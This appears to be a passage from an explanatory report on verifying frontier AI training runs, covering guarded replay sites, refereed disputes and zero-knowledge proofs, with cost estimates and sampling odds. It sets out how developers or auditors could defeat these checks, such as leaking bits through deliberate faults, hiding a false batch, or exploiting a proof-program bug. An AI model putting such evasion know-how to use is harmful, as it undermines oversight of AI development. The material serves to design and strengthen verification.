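The verdict can also reveal secrets. An auditor who could run any program could test whether the learning rate was above a certain value, then repeat the test with other values. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one number out of a million. The developer therefore needs to approve the programs before they run, or at least limit the number of answers that leave the site.

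### Leaking by failing on purpose

A site that releases only "passed" or "failed" can still leak other information, because it sometimes releases no verdict. Suppose the auditor's system is programmed to check whether a statement about the model is true and, if it is, to return a wrong result. The three systems then disagree, and the site releases no verdict. If the statement is false, the site releases the verdict as usual, so the auditor learns one bit from whether a verdict arrives.

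Machines also malfunction, so the developer can't treat every disagreement as spying. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate before becoming suspicious, but doesn't suggest a number. The limit would also have to cover faults in the developer's system, because the developer could make it disagree whenever an unfavourable verdict seemed likely.

Cankaya counts one bit per fault, but the choice of which check to spoil can carry more. If the site reports on 28 segments separately and the agreement tolerates one fault, there are 29 possible patterns, which can encode almost five bits. With 10,000 separately reported steps and ten tolerated faults, the patterns could encode about 111 bits, enough to reveal several settings.

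The site can reduce this to one bit by releasing a single verdict for the whole sample. A fault affecting any check then blocks the whole verdict, and the auditor wouldn't know which segment had failed until the two sides investigated. Repeating the audit would give the auditor's system another chance to leak a bit, so the limit should cover repeats too.

### How large the cluster has to be

The number of chips depends on how much the auditor wants to replay and how soon it needs the result:

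chips = operations to replay ÷ (operations per chip per second × seconds until the deadline)

For H100s working at 40% of their peak rate, the example run would need about this many chips:

| Part of the run replayed | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 segments (1%) | 370 | 120 | 30 |
| 28 segments (2.8%) | 1,030 | 340 | 84 |
| 258 segments (25.8%) | 9,500 | 3,200 | 780 |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so holding the 5.7 TB training state takes at least 71 chips, and the calculations need more memory. The cluster of 30 chips would have to keep moving data to and from slower memory.

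In Cankaya's design, each of the three systems repeats the computation, so the site needs three times as many chips. At $30,000 per chip, the chips needed to replay 28 segments within 30 days would cost about $92 million, or 19% of the $480 million cost of the developer's own 16,000 chips. The share falls to 6.4% with a 90-day deadline and 1.6% with a year. Both longer deadlines meet Cankaya's 10% limit on added equipment but not the preferred 1%, and the 90-day version leaves some room under the limit for network equipment, buildings and guards.

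These are purchase prices, and one site could check many runs. But the earlier figure of $2.8 million for replaying 28 segments assumed that the auditor could rent chips at the developer's price. The auditor can't rent a guarded cluster from an ordinary cloud company, so the first few audits would cost much more.

Waiting is cheap by comparison, since storing the 28 chosen segments for a year costs about $110,000 at the storage price used earlier. But the developer could be using a forbidden model for most of that year. If the auditor chooses segments in instalments, the cluster can start replaying them before training ends. The example run takes about 69 days at 40% of the peak rate, so a 90-day replay that began shortly after training started would finish about three weeks after training ended.

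A site with only three racks would be best used to check single steps. If each rack held 72 chips as fast as an H100, replaying 28 segments would take about 14 months. But replaying 300 separate steps would take less than five days if the developer had saved the state before each one.

### How close such a site is

Scher and Thiergart estimated in late 2024 that developers could start keeping detailed training records in less than a year. They rated the feasibility of partial replay as medium, estimated that it would take one to five years to develop, and listed trusted data centres among the projects that need an early start. Baker and colleagues also list trusted clusters as unfinished work. They found that, as of early 2025, most of the open problems on their list were receiving little or no attention.

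Cankaya wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, built mostly from equipment already on the market. The splitters and one-way links exist, but the small controllers may need custom hardware. The research prototype TrustGuard is somewhat encouraging because it checks an untrusted processor's work before letting any output leave, and its checking device takes only 3,543 lines of hardware code. But TrustGuard relies on a single trusted device, and Cankaya's design is still a working draft. It does not yet specify how to install the three systems, power them and feed in data without creating new leaks.

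### What nuclear inspectors built

Arms control inspectors have faced a similar problem. An inspector can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a nuclear warhead, but a detailed measurement would reveal secrets of the design. Researchers therefore developed information barriers, closed systems that analyse the measurement and show the inspector only the conclusion.

Cankaya describes two information barriers, CIVET and TRIS. CIVET uses simple computer hardware that both sides can inspect completely and software that they develop together. It analyses the detector data and displays only "go" or "no go". TRIS is similar but uses hardware made for one operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

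These systems are good precedents for releasing only a short verdict, but their task was far simpler. A barrier for warheads processes one measurement, while a replay site must hold an entire model and perform at least 10^19 operations for every step. Even so, according to Cankaya, researchers in three decades of work on nuclear verification never built a mutually trusted electronic system more complex than a very basic chip. This is why Cankaya's design relies on separate computers that check each other.

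### Whether rival states would accept a site

Shavit is fairly optimistic and recommends that companies and governments start building neutral clusters now, partly because outside auditors could also use them to test models. But he expects that keeping the clusters compatible with the developers' chips will be difficult. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they don't think states can rely on the technical methods until researchers have built them and tried hard to break them.

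Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful, calling mutually trusted computing "a tall order". They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. In one version, groups of 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The chips can still answer text prompts, but the groups can't work together efficiently on a large training run. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. This could replace replay in a treaty that bans large training runs, but not in one that permits them and restricts their data or methods, because inspectors would learn nothing about the data or methods used.

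Cankaya believes separate computers can solve the problem of trust, but also writes that there is "practically no tolerance" for leaks to the auditor. It is still undecided whether each data centre should have its own site, which would mean more places to guard, or share one with others, which would mean moving secret files between buildings.

Much of the disagreement depends on which secrets a state most wants to protect. A state that mainly fears losing the weights should find a well-guarded site acceptable, since even a steady leak would take centuries to transmit them. But a leak of a few minutes could be too much for a state that mainly fears losing its methods, and nobody has yet shown that a site can prevent one. The two sides could reduce that risk by first testing the site on models that are a year or two old, whose methods are probably less valuable, but they would then discover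 violations a year or two late.

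## Checking with less replay: refereed disputes and cryptographic proofs

An auditor who can't build a large replay site can leave most of the computation to someone else. In a refereed dispute, a second party repeats the training, and the auditor steps in only if the two results differ. With a cryptographic proof, the developer does the extra computation itself and produces a short file that the auditor can check on a laptop.

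### How a referee finds the first wrong operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) sets out a dispute procedure for clients who pay outside companies to train a model. The client gives the same job to two companies and accepts the result if their final hashes match. If the hashes differ, a referee, who may be the client, finds out which company is wrong.

1. Both companies send hashes of the training state from, say, 20 points in the run. The referee finds the first point at which they differ.
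2. Both companies repeat the training between that point and the one before it, and send hashes from more closely spaced points. They continue until they have narrowed the disagreement to one step.
3. Both repeat that step and hash the inputs and output of every operation, including those that calculate the gradient and update the weights. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ.
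4. The referee decides who is wrong about that operation.

The referee can often decide without calculating anything. If the companies disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks up the correct one in the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, it must have come from the training data, the state before the step, or an earlier operation they both agreed on. The honest company can show the input's source with a few hashes from a Merkle tree. The referee has to calculate only when both companies name the same operation and the same inputs but report different outputs.

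Suppose a second company repeats the example run and first disagrees with the developer at the end of segment 412. To find the step where their results first differ, both repeat that segment for $100,000 each, unless they already hashed the state after every step. If the hashes first differ after step 411,350, both repeat that step for $100 each to find the first operation they disagree on. That operation might be a multiplication by one of the model's largest matrices, which in Llama 3.1 hold about 870 million weights each. If the companies hashed the work on each 2,048-token text separately, the referee has to perform about 3.6 trillion arithmetic operations. That is one ten-millionth of the step's arithmetic, and an H100 could do it in about four thousandths of a second at its peak rate.

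Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee does about a hundredth of the work of running the model. They didn't time a dispute, but they did time the hashing. On a computer with an Apple M3 chip, hashing the weights and optimizer state took 2.5 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 8 billion. By their calculation, each company would repeat less than 6% of the run during a dispute with 20 points per round. With 100 points, it would repeat about 1%, but the checkpoints of the 8-billion-parameter model would take up a few terabytes instead of a few hundred gigabytes. The procedure also requires training to be exactly reproducible, which is why the researchers wrote RepOps.

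### Who repeats the run

The referee has little work to do because another party has already repeated the whole training run. In the example, that repetition costs another $100 million before any dispute begins.

The method also fails if nobody is honest. If both companies are dishonest and report different results, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's false result. If they report the same false result, there is no dispute to settle. If the second company had a 10% chance of secretly working with the developer, a false record would get through at least 10% of the time. Adding an equally reliable, independent third company would reduce this to 1% and cost another $100 million.

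The second company also needs the code and all the data, which few developers of frontier models would hand over. For an audit, it would make more sense for a guarded replay site to act as the second company and repeat only the sampled segments. This wouldn't raise the chance of selecting a false segment. But if the site's result differed from the record, or Cankaya's three systems disagreed, a referee could settle the dispute by looking at one matrix containing about 0.2% of the model's weights.

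### What a proof of a training step must show

A zero-knowledge proof convinces an auditor that someone knows secret values for which a public calculation gives a public result, and reveals nothing else about those values. For a training step, the secret values are the weights, the optimizer state, the data and every intermediate number. The public values are the hashes to which the developer has committed. The proof has to show that:

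- the weights and optimizer state before the step match their commitment
- the batch is the one that the committed data order assigns to this step
- the model's predictions, their errors and the gradient follow from those weights and that batch
- the new weights follow from the gradient under the declared update rule, and match the next commitment

To produce a proof, the developer first turns the calculation into equations between whole numbers, called constraints. Every entry in the product of two matrices is a long sum, and a method called sumcheck lets the developer prove such a sum in a series of rounds, about 30 for a billion terms. In each round, the auditor sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula. A false claim would pass only if the random numbers happened to suit it, which is extremely unlikely. For functions hard to write as equations, the developer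 proves that each input-output pair appears in a table both sides have agreed on.

Checking a proof usually takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is slow. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in their survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, these values and the related data take up 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, so the software has to process one layer at a time.

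### What current systems can prove

The usual baseline is zkLLM, a 2024 system. It took 803 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had correctly processed 2,048 tokens. The proof covers only the forward pass, not the gradient computation or the weight update.

Work on proofs of training has so far concentrated on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The VeriLoRA paper, which describes one such system, reports that a proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran the system on a 7-billion-parameter model, the proof took 5,000 times as long as the step for a text of 64 tokens and 11,100 times as long for 2,048 tokens. If the higher factor applied to the example run, proving one $100 step would cost about $1.1 million. The factor could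 well be higher for pretraining, because it updates every weight.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports only 17 to 31 seconds for a LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, but the survey lists the model's size as not reported, so the speed is hard to compare. The system can combine the proofs of all the steps into one 4–6 MB certificate. It replaces floating-point numbers with a simpler format that suits proofs, and the resulting model had 2–3% higher perplexity, meaning it predicted text slightly less well.

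The survey collects these and other results from the systems' own developers:

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one forward pass | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 seconds per token |
| Attestable | use of a model | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
| DeepProve | a whole generated text | 270 million | 0.69 seconds per token |
| VeriLoRA | one LoRA step | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step |
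| VeriDP | differentially private training | 11 million | 0.34–8.5 seconds per training example |
| zkLLMPoT | a checkpoint's score on chosen texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

The times come from different chips, number formats and security levels, so they give only a rough ranking. Even so, Attestable's time per token is about a twentieth of zkLLM's for a model more than twice as large, partly because Attestable works directly with 8-bit integers.

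zkLLMPoT examines only a finished checkpoint, so the amount of computation it needs doesn't depend on how long the training run was. This also means it can't show how the developer trained the model, and a model that was additionally trained on forbidden data could pass.

### Proving a random sample of requests

Sampling makes even slow proofs useful. Cankaya imagines a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day with a 13-billion-parameter model. After the operator has committed to all the answers, the auditor picks some at random and asks for proofs. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeed, the auditor can draw the following conclusions with 95% confidence:

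| GPUs producing proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs per day | Highest share of false answers | False answers that could remain per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | about 110 | 2.7% | 460 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | about 1,100 | 0.28% | 48 million |
| 100 | 0.05% | about 11,000 | 0.028% | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | about 108,000 | 0.0028% | 480,000 |

With 100 GPUs, an auditor can show that fewer than 0.028% of the answers were false by checking only one request in 1.6 million. Whether that is enough depends on the rule being enforced. The audit would show that a company almost always used an approved model, but it could easily miss a few thousand requests for help with a weapon.

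Cankaya also considers a model 100 times as large. In zkLLM's tests, the compute needed for a proof grew with the square root of the model's size, so each proof would take ten times as much and the auditor would need 1,000 GPUs for the same 0.028%. Nobody has tested this pattern at that size. If the compute grew in proportion to the model's size, the proofs would take 10,000 GPUs, or 5% of the fleet.

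These calculations assume that one proof covers all the tokens of a request in a single pass. But a model generates one token at a time, and some proof systems would have to prove each token separately, processing the whole context each time. A 10,000-token answer would then need 10,000 proofs, and 100 GPUs would prove about one such request a day.

Newer systems avoid most of this overhead by proving a whole text at once. When Xia and colleagues ran DeepProve on a 270-million-parameter model, a proof for 32 generated tokens took 352 seconds and one for 512 tokens took 1,319 seconds, less than four times as long for sixteen times as much text. But the 512-token proof needed 254 GB of the host computer's memory, and the researchers couldn't get the system to work with a 7-billion-parameter model.

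All of this concerns the use of a finished model. A training step takes much more computation than a request, because it processes millions of tokens and also calculates a gradient. At VeriLoRA's higher factor, proving 299 steps of the example run would cost about $330 million, so an auditor of training has to sample within each step as well.

### A blueprint for training proofs

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the auditor pick some steps at random, and then some of the numbers within each step. The developer repeats each chosen step on ordinary chips and passes the results to a proof program. Without repeating the rest of the step, the program confirms that the selected numbers match the hashes from training and that each one follows from its inputs.

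Most earlier proof systems check a simplified version of the model that uses whole numbers. The blueprint would check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed. It splits every number into its sign, exponent and digits, and uses whole-number equations to test whether the chips multiplied, added and rounded correctly. The researchers estimate that this takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and the addition that follows it.

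For each matrix, the auditor selects 4,605 entries. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4,605, or about 10^-20. The check is much weaker when fewer entries are wrong. If 0.01% are wrong, it has a 37% chance of finding at least one. If a single entry is wrong in a matrix of 2,048 by 16,384, the chance of finding it is about 0.014%.

Freivalds' algorithm checks a matrix product with much less computation than repeating the multiplication. To test whether A × B = C, the auditor picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. This works when the arithmetic is exact, but on a real chip the two sides round differently, so an honest result would fail. A version that tolerated rounding could cut the computation needed for the blueprint's proofs by a factor of 10 to 100, and the researchers list it as an open problem. Training in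 8-bit whole numbers would also avoid the rounding problem, but they know of no frontier model pretrained entirely this way.

#### The opening proof

Before the first proof, the developer commits to a training plan, including the data, the starting weights and the model's design. The auditor then picks random items from the data. The developer trains for one step on them and proves that they came from the committed data and that the step followed the plan. The developer can't prepare this step in advance because it can't predict the items. Proving a small batch would cost about $1,000. This proof shows only that the plan works as declared at the start, so the auditor needs more proofs from the rest of the run.

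#### Limits on total compute

The developer can also commit to a maximum number of operations before training. Each step's proof would include a running total of operations, and the developer couldn't produce a valid proof if that total exceeded the maximum. The same method could limit the number of training steps or tokens.

A developer might try to get around the limit by doing more work in each step than it declares. If the real model is wider, its weight matrices have a different shape and don't fit the committed Merkle tree. If the developer uses extra data, some of the inputs won't appear in the committed data set. Checking seven random inputs gives a 99% chance of exposing a developer that used twice the declared amount of data, and checking 49 gives the same chance if it used 10% more. Extra steps would cause extra traffic between the chips, which network taps could count.

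Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks would cost $15,000–25,000, less than 0.03% of the cost of a $100 million run. But counting the steps requires taps on the links between chips, and engineers still have to develop these taps. The total also leaves out computing outside the declared run, such as generating synthetic data.

### What the proofs would cost

For a general audit, the researchers suggest combining many small proofs with a few large ones. They assume a $100 million run of 100,000 steps and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

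| What one proof covers | Projected cost | Number of proofs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | up to $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forwards or backwards | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full step | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |
| All proofs | | | $326,000 |

This is only 0.33% of the budget, but it gives less assurance than the number of proofs suggests, because a false step can contain just one false operation. If a developer secretly trains on a different batch, every later operation in the step can be correct for that batch, leaving a mismatch only where the data enters the model. The developer could also move the mismatch elsewhere. A step has more than 2,600 matrix multiplications, so a proof of one random operation will probably miss the mismatch. If 1% of the steps are false and each of those contains one mismatch, all the proofs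 in the table together have about a 17% chance of finding one.

To have a 95% chance of catching a developer who falsified 1% of the steps, the auditor would need about 299 full-step proofs, which would cost $4.2 million. The researchers give a range of $7–14 million for 500 to 1,000 such proofs. With 1,000, the chance of missing that developer falls to about 0.004%.

Even $4.2 million may be far too low for the example run. The researchers calculated the $14,000 figure for a step of 2,048 tokens, whereas a step of the example run processes 15.6 million. Training on 2,048 tokens costs about 1.3 cents at the example run's prices, so the proof costs around a million times as much as the work it checks.

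The auditor could spread the sampled entries over the whole batch, which would keep most of the proof the same size, but every entry of the gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. At 90 constraints per multiplication, these longer sums would raise the cost of a full-step proof to about $3 million, and 299 such proofs would cost more than $900 million. The developer could probably avoid much of this cost by committing to partial sums for smaller groups of texts, but the blueprint doesn't give a price for this.

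The researchers describe their overhead of 2–10% as roughly five orders of magnitude lower than an earlier estimate, reported by Baker and colleagues, that proofs would cost 5×10^5 times as much as the training. The comparison is misleading because the earlier estimate is for proving everything, while the 2–10% is mostly the cost of making the run reproducible and hashing it, with proofs for only a small sample. At the earlier rate, proving the whole example run would cost $50 trillion, and proving 299 steps would cost $15 billion. Using the blueprint's figures, the same 299 steps would cost $4.2 million to $900 million. That is still a large improvement, but much of the overall saving comes from proving so little of the run.

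Replaying 299 steps would cost only $30,000, and replay and proofs both need the saved state from before each step. The advantage of proofs is that the model and data never have to enter a machine the auditor controls. The auditor would see only hashes, the number of layers and the model's approximate size. The proofs could be worth $4.2 million to two states that can't agree on a replay site. The chips alone for a three-rack site would cost about $6.5 million.

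### What researchers still have to demonstrate

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the slowdown from exact reproducibility on a 7-billion-parameter model and tested a prototype of the hashing program. The proof costs are all projections. They are based on the assumptions that a GPU can process a million constraints a second, which the researchers say may be optimistic, and that each multiplication takes about 90 constraints, though the figure could be anywhere from 50 to 150.

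They expect a working system could be ready in about 36 months, around mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The timetable depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving that backpropagation, the method that calculates the gradient, was done correctly. VeriDP can do this for small networks that use whole numbers, but nobody has done it for a language model in the floating-point arithmetic of real chips. The researchers' first target is a model with a million parameters, about 1/400,000 the size of the example run's model. If such a proof turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the whole system.

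Several other parts are missing:

- The auditor needs a reliable way to match the traffic on a network link to the numbers in the training record. Today's communication software doesn't use a fixed public format.
- Network taps can't see the traffic between chips inside the same server.
- The blueprint doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many current models have this design.
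- Developers need software that converts ordinary training code into the detailed plan that the proof program reads.

Hardware faults could also cause honest developers to fail the check. The researchers estimate that a run the size of Llama 3.1's would suffer between 100 and 1,000 silent errors. If each error spoiled a different step of the example run, a random sample of 299 steps to prove would have a 3–26% chance of including at least one spoiled step. The developer couldn't prove that step, so the auditor would still have to investigate failures, as with ordinary replay.

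### Errors in the proof program

The mathematics behind a proof can be sound while the program that applies it has a bug. A missing constraint is particularly dangerous. For example, a program that checks whether 17 ÷ 5 is 3 with remainder 2 should test that 5 × 3 + 2 = 17 and that the remainder is smaller than 5. If the programmer forgot the second test, someone could prove that the answer is 2 with remainder 7, because 5 × 2 + 7 is also 17.

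Xia and colleagues found a similar problem in the public version of zkLLM that they modified for their tests. It rejected damaged inputs and incomplete weight files, but it still accepted the proof after someone changed the weights' values. The code didn't connect those values to the statement it was proving, so an auditor using it would have learned nothing about which weights the operator had used.

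A developer who discovers such a bug can use it in every proof, so more samples don't help. By contrast, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that a bug in the converter that turns training code into a plan would make an honest developer's proof fail and wouldn't help a dishonest one.

A correct proof can also be misleading if it doesn't establish what the auditor needs to know. The survey describes an attack in which a company keeps the declared size and design of a large model but chooses weights that make it behave like a much smaller one. The proof is valid because the company did run the declared calculation with those weights. To rule out this attack, the auditor also has to know where the weights came from.

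Before relying on a proof program, auditors should test it on many deliberately false records, including some with only one wrong weight or rounding. They could also replay some of the proven steps on a guarded machine. At $100 per step, replaying 100 steps would cost $10,000 plus storage for the saved states, and a mismatch could reveal a bug that more proofs would not find.
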